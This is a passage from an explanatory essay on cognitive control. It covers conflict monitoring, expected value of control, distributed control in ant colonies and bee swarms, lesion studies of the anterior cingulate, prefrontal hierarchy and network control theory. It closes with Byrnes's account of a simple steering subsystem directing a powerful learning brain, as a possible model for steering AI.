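They keep that assumption for difficult situations, and much of control remained unexplained because they did not at first describe how the supervisory system works. Shallice and Paul Burgess later divided it into eight processes, including goal setting, monitoring and retrieving memories of past events. Cooper considers this division relatively coarse. More recent versions have fewer functions and link them to regions of the frontal lobes, but he points out that these versions still need computational models to show that the proposed functions would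 produce the observed behaviour.

The model also needs something to activate the supervisor at the right moment. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) cite a list of situations that demand a lot of control, including planning, correcting errors, resisting temptation and performing unfamiliar actions. A person can recognise such situations easily, but a mechanism needs some measurable sign of them. Botvinick and colleagues argue that without one, control remains a homunculus that "just knows" when to step in.

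### Conflict as a signal for more control

Botvinick and colleagues propose that the sign is conflict, which they define as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations. In a simple network for the Stroop task, one unit stands for the answer "red" and another for "green", and each inhibits the other. The conflict between them is

conflict = w · a₁ · a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two units and w is the strength of the inhibition. If w is 1 and the activations are 0.9 and 0.1, one answer clearly dominates and the conflict is 0.09. If both activations are 0.5, the conflict is 0.25. It is zero when only one unit is active, and it rises to 0.81 when both are at 0.9. With more than two possible answers, the formula adds up the products for all pairs, so three units at 0.5 produce a conflict of 0.75. The calculation uses no information about what the answers mean.

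A second formula turns conflict into control:

C(next) = λ · C(now) + (1 − λ) · (α · conflict + β)

C is the strength of control on a given trial, λ sets how slowly it changes, and α and β are scaling constants. The rule computes a running average of recent conflict, giving older trials progressively less weight.

Botvinick and colleagues applied it to the flanker task, in which people identify the middle letter of a row such as SSHSS and try to ignore the others. In their model, C determines how much attention goes to the middle position, up to a maximum of 3, and the two sides split the rest equally. Suppose that λ is 0.5, α is 4, β is 1 and C starts at 1.4. A row of mixed letters produces a conflict of 0.25, so C rises to 0.7 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.7, and each side's share of attention falls from 0.8 to 0.65. If the next row has five identical letters and produces a conflict of 0.09, C falls to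 1.53.

After a row with conflicting letters, people respond faster to another such row but more slowly to a row of identical letters, as one would expect if they had narrowed their attention. The simulation reproduced this pattern. A model of the Stroop task with the same kind of feedback reproduced the finding that words interfere less with naming the ink color when word and color often mismatch.

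The theory also explains why people respond more slowly and accurately for a few trials after a mistake. Many mistakes in such tasks happen because the person presses a button before the brain has finished processing the stimulus. The correct response then becomes active before the wrong one has faded, so conflict peaks just after the mistake. This conflict can make the system more cautious without a part that compares the response with the right answer.

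Botvinick and colleagues thus reject the assumption that choosing well how much control to apply takes intelligence, since a plain number is enough. The number can also trigger a more intelligent process, such as an elaborate search. As an example of a crude trigger, they mention Soar, a computer architecture for problem solving, which begins to work on a problem when it reaches an impasse, for example when its rules select two incompatible actions.

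But the number does not determine what kind of control would help. In the Stroop model it strengthens colour naming, in the flanker model it focuses attention on the middle letter, and in a third model it makes the system less ready to respond, because the researchers gave α a negative value. The researchers chose the remedy in each case, whereas a person starting an unfamiliar task has to find it themselves.

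High conflict does not always mean that something is going wrong. When people have to complete a word that begins with FI, words such as FISH, FIND and FIRE all become active, so conflict in the model is high, although any of these words would be correct.

The psychologist James Schmidt has raised a more basic objection. He argues that ordinary learning of associations explains the effects that others attribute to conflict monitoring. Suppose the word RED appears in red ink on 70% of its trials. People learn that the word predicts the answer, so they respond quickly when the prediction is right and slowly when it is wrong. If the word and ink rarely match, the word predicts the answer poorly and this slowing disappears. Interference would therefore depend on how common mismatches are, even if no part of the brain measured conflict. Memory could likewise explain some of the effects of one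 trial on the next. Verbruggen (2016) notes in *Executive Control of Actions Across Time and Space* that people store a stimulus together with their response to it, and retrieve both when the stimulus reappears.

Cooper describes a model by Marsha Lovett that reproduces many findings from the Stroop task through learning and memory, without a unit that measures conflict. These findings include some that Botvinick and colleagues had simulated. The model has two competing rules, one for reading the word and one for naming the ink colour. A rule becomes more likely to win after it has helped to achieve the goal, and less likely after it has failed. The model also retrieves a colour name faster if it has used that name recently.

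Schmidt's objection does not account for all the evidence. In the Stroop experiment that Botvinick and colleagues simulated, matching and mismatching trials were equally common in every block. The experimenters varied only the share of neutral trials, from 25% to 75%. Words therefore predicted the ink colour about equally well in every block, so associations between words and colours do not obviously explain why interference changed. Later experiments that excluded exact repetitions and predictive stimuli still found some adjustment from trial to trial. Part of this remaining adjustment may come from people learning the rhythm of their own responses, as Schmidt has suggested.

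Conflict monitoring is a plausible but unestablished explanation of what remains. The dispute matters less for the regress argument, because neither explanation needs an intelligent part to adjust control, and Schmidt's does not need a monitor either.

### Weighing whether control is worth it

More control usually improves performance, but people do not apply as much as they can. They avoid mentally demanding tasks and will even give up some reward to escape them. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, propose that the brain weighs the benefits of control against its cost:

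EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) · Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The expected value of control (EVC) depends on the control signal and the person's state, which includes their circumstances and motivation. A signal has an identity, such as "name the ink", and an intensity. Its EVC is the probability of each possible outcome times that outcome's value, summed over all outcomes, minus the cost of the signal, which rises with its intensity. The brain chooses the signal with the highest EVC.

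Suppose a correct answer in the Stroop task earns 10 points and a mistake earns nothing. The person can apply no extra control, moderate control or strong control. The last column gives the results if the reward rises to 30 points.

| Control | Chance of a correct answer | Cost | EVC for 10 points | EVC for 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Moderate | 0.85 | 1 | 7.5 | 24.5 |
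| Strong | 0.95 | 3 | 6.5 | 25.5 |

When the reward is 10 points, moderate control is best, because strong control costs 2 more and adds only 1 point of expected reward. When the reward is 30 points, strong control is worth its cost. If the colours are so hard to see that strong control raises the chance of a correct answer only from 0.50 to 0.55, the EVC of strong control for a 10-point reward is 2.5, compared with 5 for no control, and the person does better not to try. A rule that always increased control in response to conflict would waste effort here.

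The experiments in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* support this part of the theory. Participants performed best when they expected both a high reward and a strong link between their effort and their chance of getting it. According to *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*, people tend to respond faster when good performance earns a reward and more cautiously when poor performance incurs a penalty. A single cost-benefit calculation can predict both patterns.

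The full theory looks further ahead, because the value of an outcome includes what it makes possible later:

Value(outcome) = immediate reward + γ · (highest EVC available after that outcome)

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards. If a correct answer earns 10 points and leads to another task whose best EVC is 7.5, then with γ = 0.8 the answer is worth 10 + 6 = 16 points.

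This makes the theory much more demanding. With three signals and two possible outcomes, each trial has six branches, so ten trials have about 60 million possible sequences. The brain surely does not work through them one by one, which raises the question of who or what does the calculation.

Shenhav and colleagues answer that the work is divided among brain regions. Several regions represent the values of events. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, uses this information to estimate the EVC of possible signals and select one. The lateral prefrontal cortex, nearer the outside of the head, then implements it. This claim about where each step happens can be tested, but it does not explain how the cells there estimate probabilities or find candidate signals. Shenhav et al. (2016) present the theory as a description of the problem that selecting control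 signals has to solve, along with candidate algorithms for solving it.

One possible algorithm learns the values instead of calculating them. If the stored value of strong control is 6 and the person then earns 10, the brain could move the stored value a tenth of the way towards 10, to 6.4. Many such corrections would produce a usable estimate without forecasting future trials. Shenhav and colleagues cite evidence that the dorsal anterior cingulate responds to such differences between expected and actual reward.

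A brain that worked this way would resemble the learner with a table of past rewards, while one that imagined the consequences of each signal would be a planner. The EVC formula fits both, so we can't tell how intelligent the controlling part is from evidence that people act as the formula predicts.

The details remain in dispute. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* says the computations behind the region's roles in learning and control are still unclear. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* challenges a recent experiment's conclusion that learning explains activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate better than control does.

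In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) argue that expected value of control (EVC) theory avoids the regress because it needs only local computations and feedback loops. They object that theories in which a higher system steps in when a habit goes wrong don't explain what controls that system. Other researchers have simulated the choice of a control signal as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence, in which a signal is selected when the evidence for it reaches a threshold. On this view, the controller compares options by their expected results, but the comparison runs automatically and needs no further controller.

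That is a good answer to the regress argument, provided that some simple mechanism also supplies the options and the estimates. The calculation takes time, as it did for the planner in the first section, so at some point the brain must calculate without first working out whether it should.

Eder and Dignath applied the theory to their own lemonade experiment. Participants learned which symbols went with red or yellow lemonade and which keys earned each. When a symbol appeared, they pressed the key for the matching lemonade more often, a tendency that resembles a habit. The experimenters then made one lemonade taste bad. When participants had to drink their earnings right after each block of trials, the symbol for the spoiled lemonade no longer had this effect. In earlier studies with milder treatments, such as letting smokers have a cigarette before they worked for more, similar tendencies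 had persisted. Eder and Dignath suggest that only a large loss of value justifies the effort of overriding a habit.

In a second version of the experiment, participants took the lemonade home in bottles. The effect of the symbol disappeared in the first block and returned in the second. Eder and Dignath suggest that people give an unpleasant drink less weight the further away in time it is, but the difference between the blocks was not statistically significant. They acknowledge that they fitted their account to the results afterwards. Nobody measured how demanding control was in these experiments, so the account could fit a wide range of results. A better test would be whether the habit returns, even for a very unpleasant drink, when overriding it becomes demanding enough, as they predict.

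### Dividing the executive

Around 2000, many psychologists concluded that positing a single executive did not explain control. Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver proposed dividing the executive into simple processes, under the slogan "Let a hundred idiots flourish!" Their proposal is close to Dennett's reply to the regress problem, since no single process would have the abilities that the theory had to explain.

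An influential study by Akira Miyake and colleagues (2000) seemed to begin this division of executive control. They gave 137 people nine simple tasks and found that the scores fitted three related but separable functions, which were switching between tasks, updating the contents of memory and inhibiting unwanted responses. But test scores do not show how these functions work. Cooper points out that the study lacked a detailed account of how each function contributes to each task, and that other researchers have since proposed many more functions without agreeing on a list.

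The Stroop task illustrates the problem. Miyake and colleagues counted it as a test of inhibition, which suggests that people succeed by suppressing the urge to read. In the standard computer model of the task, however, the instruction strengthens the pathway for colour naming until it is stronger than the pathway for reading. The units for the two answers inhibit each other automatically, and no special process suppresses reading. If this model is right, differences in people's Stroop performance could reflect how well they strengthen the relevant pathway.

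People respond more slowly just after switching tasks, and some psychologists attribute the delay to a control process that reconfigures the mind for the new task. Sam Gilbert and Shallice added a simpler mechanism to the Stroop model, in which some activation from the previous task carries over and competes with the new one. With this addition, the model could simulate effects of switching between reading and colour naming, so the delay does not have to be time that a controller spends reconfiguring the mind.

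Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, argue that dividing the executive into functions has mostly replaced one homunculus with several. Saying that someone stopped because of good "response inhibition" only redescribes the success. Their example is a task in which people respond quickly to a stimulus but must hold back if a further signal, such as a tone, follows it. Researchers often treat a long estimated stopping time as a sign of weak inhibition, but people who are slow to notice the signal also stop late. Verbruggen and colleagues admit that some of their own earlier work overlooked this.

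One proposal is to explain control by three basic processes. Signal detection registers a relevant event, action selection determines the response, and action execution produces the movement. Detection and selection are described as races in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold.

Their example is a choice between crisps and a carrot. Suppose an action needs 100 units of evidence before it is chosen. Evidence for eating the crisps grows by 5 units per step and evidence for eating the carrot by 4, so the crisps win after 20 steps, when the carrot has 80. If the person has prepared beforehand so that the carrot starts at 30 units, it reaches the threshold after 18 steps and wins. All the control in this example took place before the food appeared, although an observer might say that the person resisted temptation at the table.

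Preparation can turn a deliberate action into something like a reflex. McLaren was on his bicycle, about to turn into a side road, and an oncoming driver was waiting to turn into the same road. When McLaren signalled with his arm, the driver turned and knocked him down. Verbruggen and colleagues suspect that the driver had prepared the turn so fully that an arm movement was enough to trigger it. The anecdote proves little, but experiments also support this idea. The irrelevant word STOP inside a stimulus slowed people's responses in tasks where they sometimes had to stop, but not in a task where they could always respond.

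Practice has a similar effect. People respond more slowly to a stimulus after they have held back a response to it, sometimes only once. An act of control can thus become an association that the stimulus triggers, even when the person has no reason to stop. This makes it hard to draw a firm line between an executive and the habits it controls. Verbruggen (2016) concludes that control emerges from a network of competing and interacting processes, without a separate system at the top.

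The framework drops the assumption that intelligent behaviour needs one inner controller, but Verbruggen and colleagues concede that a homunculus is still "lurking" in it. In a simulation of the choice between crisps and a carrot, the researcher decides that there are two options, connects each to the right stimulus and sets the thresholds, whereas a person in a new situation has to do all this alone.

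Part of the answer is that people learn rules and reuse them. In one model that Verbruggen describes, a network had to respond to a single feature of its stimuli, such as colour, while the particular colours changed. With training, the part that stood for the prefrontal cortex developed a stable pattern for "colour" in general without a programmer having to specify it, and this pattern then favoured colour over other features. People can also combine old rules to follow new instructions. Someone who hears "tap your right foot when you see an x" can do so at once because they already know how to look for letters and tap a foot.

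*A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control* goes further and replaces the executive with three parts. One memory holds the current task, another holds learned rules, and an engine applies the strongest rule that matches the contents of working memory. The engine does not need to understand the task. When a person adds 47 and 25, for instance, the engine might apply a rule for the digits 7 and 5 that writes down 2 and carries 1. This changes the contents of working memory, so another rule matches. The same system can search for a route to the goal if none is known, so a planner could run on an engine that only matches and applies rules.

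All these models still need a goal. In an experiment, the goal comes from the instructions, and a child's goal often comes from a parent. Verbruggen says it is less obvious where the goals that people set themselves come from, although researchers have made some progress. A complete theory would have to explain how a person drops one task partway through for another that nobody has mentioned.

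## Whether the brain has a dedicated controller

Where control happens in the brain is a separate question from how intelligent it is. Even if simple processes can replace an inner executive, they might all sit in one region, which would then specialise in control without being intelligent, as a thermostat does in a house. A brain could also compare options and predict their results without any region that specialises in control.

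Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden (2017), in *Control without Controllers*, point out that most research on executive control starts by assuming specialised modules in distinct places in the brain. This seems natural because controlling a process is conceptually different from carrying it out. They propose a distributed alternative, in which many units each do some of the work and some of the controlling, and control emerges from simple rules about how the units affect one another. They first review insect colonies and other animal groups, because few people have good intuitions about distributed systems, and then look for signs of the same organisation in research on the brain.

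### Control in insect colonies

Harvester ants adjust their foraging according to how often waiting ants meet returning ones. In Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants*, the biologist Deborah Gordon describes testing this with scented glass beads. Changing how often the ants came across the beads was enough to change the colony's behaviour.

Encounters also help to distribute ants among jobs. In one experiment, Gordon put out toothpicks that some workers had to clear away. This directly affected only those workers, but other groups also changed their activity, because an ant's activity depends on how often she meets ants doing other jobs. When the disturbances stopped after several days, the colony kept behaving as if they were continuing, so it had a kind of memory that no single ant needed to have. Gordon explains in the World Economic Forum's *Your brain has more in common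 with an ant colony than you realised* (2019) that ants had changed jobs and positions, so the pattern of encounters took time to return to normal.

Ant foragers can respond to their colony's hunger by sensing only how much food they themselves are carrying. Foragers of many species carry liquid food home in an organ called the crop, pass it to other ants mouth to mouth, and go out again sooner when the colony is hungry. Baltiansky and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency through a computationally inexpensive forager movement rule*, found from foragers' paths through the nest that a forager tends to move deeper inside when her crop is full and towards the exit when it is nearly empty. Hungry ants empty her crop quickly, so she soon ends up outside, as if she had judged how hungry the colony was.

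Honeybees looking for a home face a choice more like those that psychologists study, because the swarm must settle on one option. Several hundred of its oldest bees search for nest sites. A scout that finds a good one returns and performs a waggle dance, which indicates the site's direction and distance, and other scouts then inspect it. American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* describes a swarm that chose a site after about 16 hours of dancing over three days in July 1997. During the first half, scouts advertised 11 sites and none dominated. One site then gradually gained support, and in the last few hours every dance was for that site.

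Scouts also stop one another from dancing, using a signal that the University of Bristol's *House-hunting honey bees shed light on how human brains come to a decision* says they direct mainly at dancers advertising a different site. Suppose 60 bees are dancing for site A and 50 for site B, no new dancers join, and every ten dancers silence one rival per step. In the first step, A loses 5 dancers and B loses 6, which leaves 55 and 44. A's lead grows from 10 to 11 even though fewer bees are dancing. After about twelve steps, only A has dancers left, roughly 31 of them.

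If the bees instead silenced any dancer they met, A would lose 6 and B would lose 5. That would leave 54 and 45, the same ratio as before, so A would never pull ahead. Scientific American reports that in simulations of real swarms, the bees also stayed split when stop signals were indiscriminate or absent. In a brain, neurons for competing actions can inhibit each other in the same way, as the units for "red" and "green" do in models of the Stroop task.

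A bee can help regulate the colony without understanding why regulation is necessary. Honeybees' stop signals reduce dancing for food, and *Hive Minded* concludes that the signalling bees probably did not know that the food's quality had changed.

The comparison with neurons has limits, however. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, a review, points out that a single insect can often process information that matters to the whole colony, whereas the abilities of neural networks come mostly from how the neurons communicate. A scout bee can inspect a hollow tree and judge whether it would make a good nest, which no neuron could do. Many bees share the work of comparing sites, but each bee judges a site with its own brain, which may have specialised controlling parts.

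Zink and colleagues (2021), in *A new era for executive function research*, apply the distributed view to people. They argue that attempts to find control mechanisms in particular regions have not led to a breakthrough, and that executive functions emerge from widespread processes that communicate through highly connected hubs. The lack of a breakthrough is weak evidence for the distributed view, because crude methods could also explain it. The hubs make the brain they describe less uniform than an ant colony, since damage to a hub should matter more than damage elsewhere.

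### Patients with brain damage

Conflict monitoring theory assigns the detection of conflict to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Brain scans show activity there during the Stroop task. But a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, just as a car's brake lights come on when the driver brakes but don't help slow the car.

Studies of patients with damage to the anterior cingulate can test whether the region is necessary for control, but the early ones were mostly small and their results conflicted. One study of 63 patients linked Stroop performance to the region, while a comparison of 16 patients with damage there and 15 without found no significant difference.

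Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, carried out a much larger test. They studied 176 patients with a stroke, tumour or similar damage mainly in either the frontal or the posterior part of the brain, along with 81 healthy people. The Stroop test was a sheet of 112 colour words, each in an ink that did not match the word, and the score was the number of ink colours a person named correctly in two minutes. Another test asked for as many words as possible beginning with S. These were the average scores:

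| Group | Ink colours named | Words beginning with S |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 108.7 | 18.4 |
| Left frontal damage | 77.4 | 11.1 |
| Right frontal damage | 94.2 | 13.7 |
| Left posterior damage | 94.0 | 15.2 |
| Right posterior damage | 108.4 | 17.3 |

Patients with left frontal damage scored significantly lower on the Stroop test than healthy people, patients with right frontal damage and patients with posterior damage. Judging from the statistics for these comparisons, probably only about 110 of the 176 patients had a Stroop score, which is still a large sample for a study of this kind.

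Strokes follow blood vessels, so they often damage two neighbouring areas together, and both can seem important even if only one is. To find out which frontal areas mattered, Cipolotti and colleagues modelled the brain as a network of small blocks with two kinds of link. One recorded how often the same patients had damage in both blocks, and the other took account of those patients' test scores. This let them separate areas associated with poor performance from areas that are merely often damaged together.

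In the word test, performance depended on areas on both the outer and the inner surface of the left frontal lobe, including part of the anterior cingulate. This showed that the method could detect effects of damage to the inner surface in these patients. For the Stroop test, the same method found only areas towards the side of the brain, in the left frontal and temporal lobes.

Cipolotti and colleagues then compared how well damage to different areas predicted Stroop scores, using a measure on which lower is better. The lateral region scored 6.37 and the anterior cingulate 12.16. A model with both regions scored 13.27, because the measure penalises complexity that does not improve predictions enough. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the lateral region, because the researchers had identified it from the same patients' Stroop scores, whereas they took the boundaries of the anterior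 cingulate region from earlier brain scans.

The total score may also be too crude to test the theory, which is mainly about how control changes from one trial to the next. Cipolotti and colleagues answer that losing the ability to apply or adjust control should lower the total. That is reasonable if adjustment affects the score much, but every word on the sheet conflicted with its ink, so the need for control hardly changed. A patient who kept the instructions in mind might have applied enough control throughout without monitoring conflict. A test that mixed matching and mismatching words and timed each answer would be more likely to reveal a loss of adjustment.

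Another limitation is that all the patients had damage on only one side, so the anterior cingulate in the other hemisphere might have compensated. The word test does not rule this out, because speech depends more on the left hemisphere and the right may be less able to take over. In an earlier study of 15 patients who had surgery on both anterior cingulates, those with larger lesions did worse on the Stroop test.

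The study is strong evidence that people can do well on a standard Stroop test with a damaged anterior cingulate. It is weaker evidence against the anterior cingulate having a role in adjusting control, and it is not evidence against a dedicated controller elsewhere in the brain. If anything, the low scores after left frontal damage make the lateral frontal lobe a better candidate for that controller.

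### Arguments against any separate controller

Cipolotti and colleagues also make conceptual arguments that would apply to a controller anywhere in the brain. One is that language models can hold long, complex conversations and choose complicated responses over simple ones, although their design includes neither a separate control mechanism nor a detector that signals when control is necessary. Such behaviour therefore does not require a dedicated controller, even if brains have one.

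This is a good argument about what is possible, but a network's design does not determine everything that develops inside it. The Sokoban network, for example, learned to plan although its designers gave it no planning program. Cipolotti and colleagues say that the activation patterns of language models do not resemble a controller either. That is much harder to establish, because a controlling part might be spread over many units and be unrecognizable until someone tests what it does. A language model also usually gets its task from a user, so its success is weak evidence about how people choose between their own goals.

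Another argument is that the idea of a conflict signal is circular. Suppose someone typing "kilo" hits the wrong key for the last letter. L is next to O on the keyboard, but typing L is no better than typing T, because either letter spoils the word. So whether two actions conflict in a way that matters depends on the person's goal and how each action would affect it. Cipolotti and colleagues argue that working this out is the controller's job, so the controller would have to do it before it could receive a useful signal.

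This is a serious problem for a detector that is supposed to recognise every conflict that matters. Botvinick and colleagues proposed a much cruder signal, which a circuit can calculate without information about goals. It will sometimes be wrong, for example when a person confidently does the wrong thing and conflict stays low. But it can still be useful if it is right often enough, as the bees' stop signals are. The argument shows that conflict in this simple sense cannot be all that guides control.

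Cipolotti and colleagues similarly object to the word "detection", because neurons are directly connected and do not observe one another. They think the word brings back the idea of an inner spectator. This seems too strict. A thermostat's sensor is also directly connected to the switch, yet it can succeed or fail at detecting a temperature without a spectator inside it.

Cipolotti and colleagues' most ambitious argument is about learning. If a controller selects one of two brain circuits, each of which produces a different action, the brain can find out whether the choice was right only from the action's consequences. Those consequences depend on both the controller and the chosen circuit, so the controller has no error signal of its own to learn from. Its knowledge could be inborn instead, but they argue that a genome is too small to specify the right choices for the whole range of human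 behaviour. They conclude that a separate controller could not support that range.

They accept that a system that learns as a whole can organise itself in any way, including as a hierarchy. In such a system, each part would learn from errors in the final output. They would still attribute control to the whole system and not to any part, so the argument depends on what counts as a controller.

The router in a mixture-of-experts model is a useful test case because it learns from the same prediction errors as the experts it selects, with no separate source of feedback. When an expert's contribution improves a prediction, training tends to raise the router's score for that expert on similar tokens. The router is still a distinct part with a specialised job, and engineers can change which experts the model uses by altering the router alone.

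The router may not count as a controller under Cipolotti and colleagues' definition, because it did not learn separately from the experts. But if it does not count, their argument rules out much less than it seems to. The expected value of control theory, for instance, does not need a region that learns in isolation. The region can learn from the rewards that follow a person's actions, even though other regions helped produce those actions.

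A system can also learn to evaluate its own intermediate steps. An experienced chess player recognises a losing position long before checkmate. That ability ultimately comes from the results of earlier games, but the player can use it before the current game ends. A brain could learn in much the same way to predict from its internal activity that a mistake is coming, though this does not show that it has a separate part for making such predictions.

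### A hierarchy in the frontal lobes

The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, is a better candidate for a dedicated controller than the anterior cingulate. According to David Badre's *What Is the Nature of the Hierarchical Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex?* (2024), most theorists accept that the lateral prefrontal cortex sends signals that coordinate systems for perception, memory and other basic processes towards a goal. Researchers disagree much more about how the region is organised internally.

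Control may belong to a single brain system that handles anything difficult. Badre describes, in *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control*, an experiment by Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues that compared hard and easy versions of many tasks, some verbal and some spatial. The hard versions activated a consistent set of regions, called the multiple demand system. According to the neuroscientist John Duncan, this system breaks a difficult problem into parts and directs attention to what each part requires.

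This supposedly single controller spans areas in the frontal and parietal lobes, the anterior cingulate, and parts of the basal ganglia, which lie deep inside the brain. Its activity divides into at least two networks. Damage to one weakens the coordination of activity within that network but not within the other, which is good evidence that they are distinct. But when Badre reviewed the research, no experiment had clearly shown that they do different jobs. He also warns that failing to find a difference between two kinds of control is not evidence for a single controller, because an imprecise experiment would also miss a real difference.

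Another possibility, which Badre's own experiments have explored, is a hierarchy that runs from the back of the lateral prefrontal cortex to the front. Suppose a person has to press the left key for red shapes and the right key for blue ones. In a harder version, the keys swap whenever the shape is a square. In a still harder version, they swap for squares only if the screen has a border. Each new condition determines how to apply the simpler rules below it. Brain scans show activity further forward when a choice depends on more levels of conditions.

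An experiment that Badre describes shows why such higher levels matter. Children and adults learned whether each cartoon character would later require a left or right key press. Before that task, they had to look through all the characters, pressing the right key to move on. The children slowed down more than the adults at characters that would later require the left key. The children had learned the rules from the instructions alone, but found it harder than the adults did to apply them only in the later task.

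Broader evidence also suggests that the front and back of the region do different work. In a meta-analysis of 14,371 brain-scan studies, Abdallah and colleagues calculated how activity at each point in the lateral prefrontal cortex changed the odds of activity elsewhere in the brain. Position from back to front accounted for about 40% of the variation in these patterns, and position from top to bottom for about 20%. The rearmost areas were most active in tasks involving eye movements and attention, and areas slightly further forward in task switching. Decision-making and thinking about other people's minds came next, followed by memory and subjective experience at the very front.

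A gradient like this does not show that the front directs the back. Studies of patients with frontal damage, and studies that disrupt activity with magnetic pulses, provide better evidence because they test what an area contributes. These studies also find differences along the region when tasks depend on more levels of rules.

But the hierarchy is less tidy than researchers first thought. They originally put its top at the very front of the brain, but Badre reports that the best candidate is now the mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is further back. He also describes a hierarchy of interacting networks that extend well beyond the frontal lobes. Derek Nee, in *Integrative frontal-parietal dynamics supporting cognitive control*, found that areas in the middle of the gradient excite areas at every level, while those at either end tend to suppress areas at other levels. So the area that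 coordinates the others may be in the middle of the gradient, where it can combine plans for the future with information about the present.

This evidence counts against a fully distributed view, in which any part of the brain can do any part of the controlling. Ants can change jobs when the colony needs them to, but the patients with left frontal damage still had a marked impairment, so other brain areas had not fully taken over. Yet a specialised area need not be very intelligent. In the task with the keys, it could keep the condition "square" active, which would strengthen one set of colour rules over another. The instruction to name the ink does much the same in the Stroop model. Choosing between conditions by their expected results would take more intelligence, but we can't tell from activity in a brain scan alone which of these an area is doing.

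### Control as a matter of degree

Instead of asking which region is the controller, one can ask how much influence each region has over the rest. Zhou, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, recommend network control theory for this purpose. It comes from engineering and treats the brain as a network of regions joined by physical connections. Its simplest form is

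x(t + 1) = A · x(t) + B · u(t)

Here x(t) lists the activity of every region at time t, and A contains the strengths of the connections between them. B specifies which regions receive the control signal u.

In a hypothetical network of three regions, a hub connects to each of two outer regions with strength 0.5, and the outer regions have no direct connection to each other. If a signal of 1 enters the hub, each outer region has an activity of 0.5 at the next step. Each then sends half of its activity back, which gives the hub an activity of 0.5, and the activity gradually dies away. One common measure of influence adds up the squares of every region's activity over time. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 for a signal that enters the hub, and 1.5 for one that enters an outer region.

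The hub has more influence than the outer regions, but they have some too, so there is no sharp line between a controller and the regions it controls. The theory can also estimate how strong a signal has to be. A signal of 2 at the hub raises the activity of one outer region to 1 in one step. Doing the same from the other outer region takes a signal of 4 and two steps. If energy is measured as the square of the signal, as it usually is in this theory, the second route takes 16 units of energy instead of 4.

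Psychologists have long described self-control as effort that helps an ideal overcome a stronger habit. Zhou, Cosme and colleagues express an early version of this idea as I + E > P, where I is the strength of the ideal, E the effort and P the strength of the habit. Network control theory offers a way to calculate something like E from the brain's connections. Zhou and colleagues report that the regions the theory identifies as effective controllers have strong, recurrent connections, and that its results agree with established findings about cognitive control. The theory also scores every other region, including those that psychologists have not considered.

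A high controllability score shows only that activity in a region can strongly affect the rest of the network. The region does not need to represent a goal or compare options, and a seizure that began there could spread just as effectively. Badre asks whether controllability applies to cognitive functions or only to brain states. Two people can follow the same rule with different patterns of activity, so moving a brain into a particular pattern is not the same as getting a person to follow a rule.

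The equation also doesn't specify where the control signal u comes from. A researcher using the theory picks a target state and calculates the signal that would produce it. A brain has to generate that signal itself, and a region could be very good at spreading it without helping to choose the target.

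## Simple steering of a powerful learner

In Steven Byrnes's account of the brain, the signals that shape what a person wants come from a small, mostly inborn part with no general understanding of the world. The rest of the brain is far larger, learns nearly everything it knows and does the planning. If he is right, a fairly crude mechanism already directs a very capable one in every human brain, and engineers might hope to direct a powerful AI in a similar way.

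### Two subsystems

Byrnes explains the division in the third part of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised in January 2026), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or general AI. His "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. The genome specifies its learning rules and rough layout but not what it learns. Its adjustable parameters, probably the strengths of its synapses, start out random, so at first it produces twitches at best.

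The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares its contents to the rules in tax software, such as attaching a certain form if the taxpayer lives in Texas. One such rule produces goosebumps when the body is cold. A longer one responds to undernourishment by causing hunger, rewarding the learning subsystem for getting food, and reducing fertility and sensitivity to pain. Byrnes has guessed, with low confidence, that a reasonably complete description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of code. The steering subsystem is therefore simple only in the sense that each of its many rules responds to a few particular signals and needs no information about the whole situation.

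The same learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning. Byrnes thinks different rewards are also the main reason human and squirrel cortexes learn different skills. In a deliberately simplified version, the squirrel's brainstem sends a reward for burying nuts in autumn, and the human brainstem sends one for gaining status. Some rules bypass the learning subsystem. A mouse that had to learn by trial and error to run from birds would probably be killed by its first mistake, but mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects birds and connects directly to another that makes them run.

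The bird detector responds to a dark blob that expands in the upper part of the visual field. The mouse's visual cortex may also learn to recognise such blobs, but the genome cannot connect that learned pattern to the circuit for running, because the neurons that will represent the pattern are not fixed in advance. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own visual system, the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Taste and smell also reach the two subsystems by separate pathways. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design, but Byrnes replies that he would put both kinds of sensory system into an AI. The inborn one recognises a few important things from birth, and the learned one can recognise things that could not have been specified in the genome, such as the smell of one particular tree.

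Concepts such as debt and popularity raise the same difficulty. They exist only as patterns in the learning subsystem, and no inborn rule can refer to neurons whose meaning depends on what a person learns. Yet people feel bad about debt and unpopularity. An essay in Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The unpleasant feeling comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no concept of a scientist.

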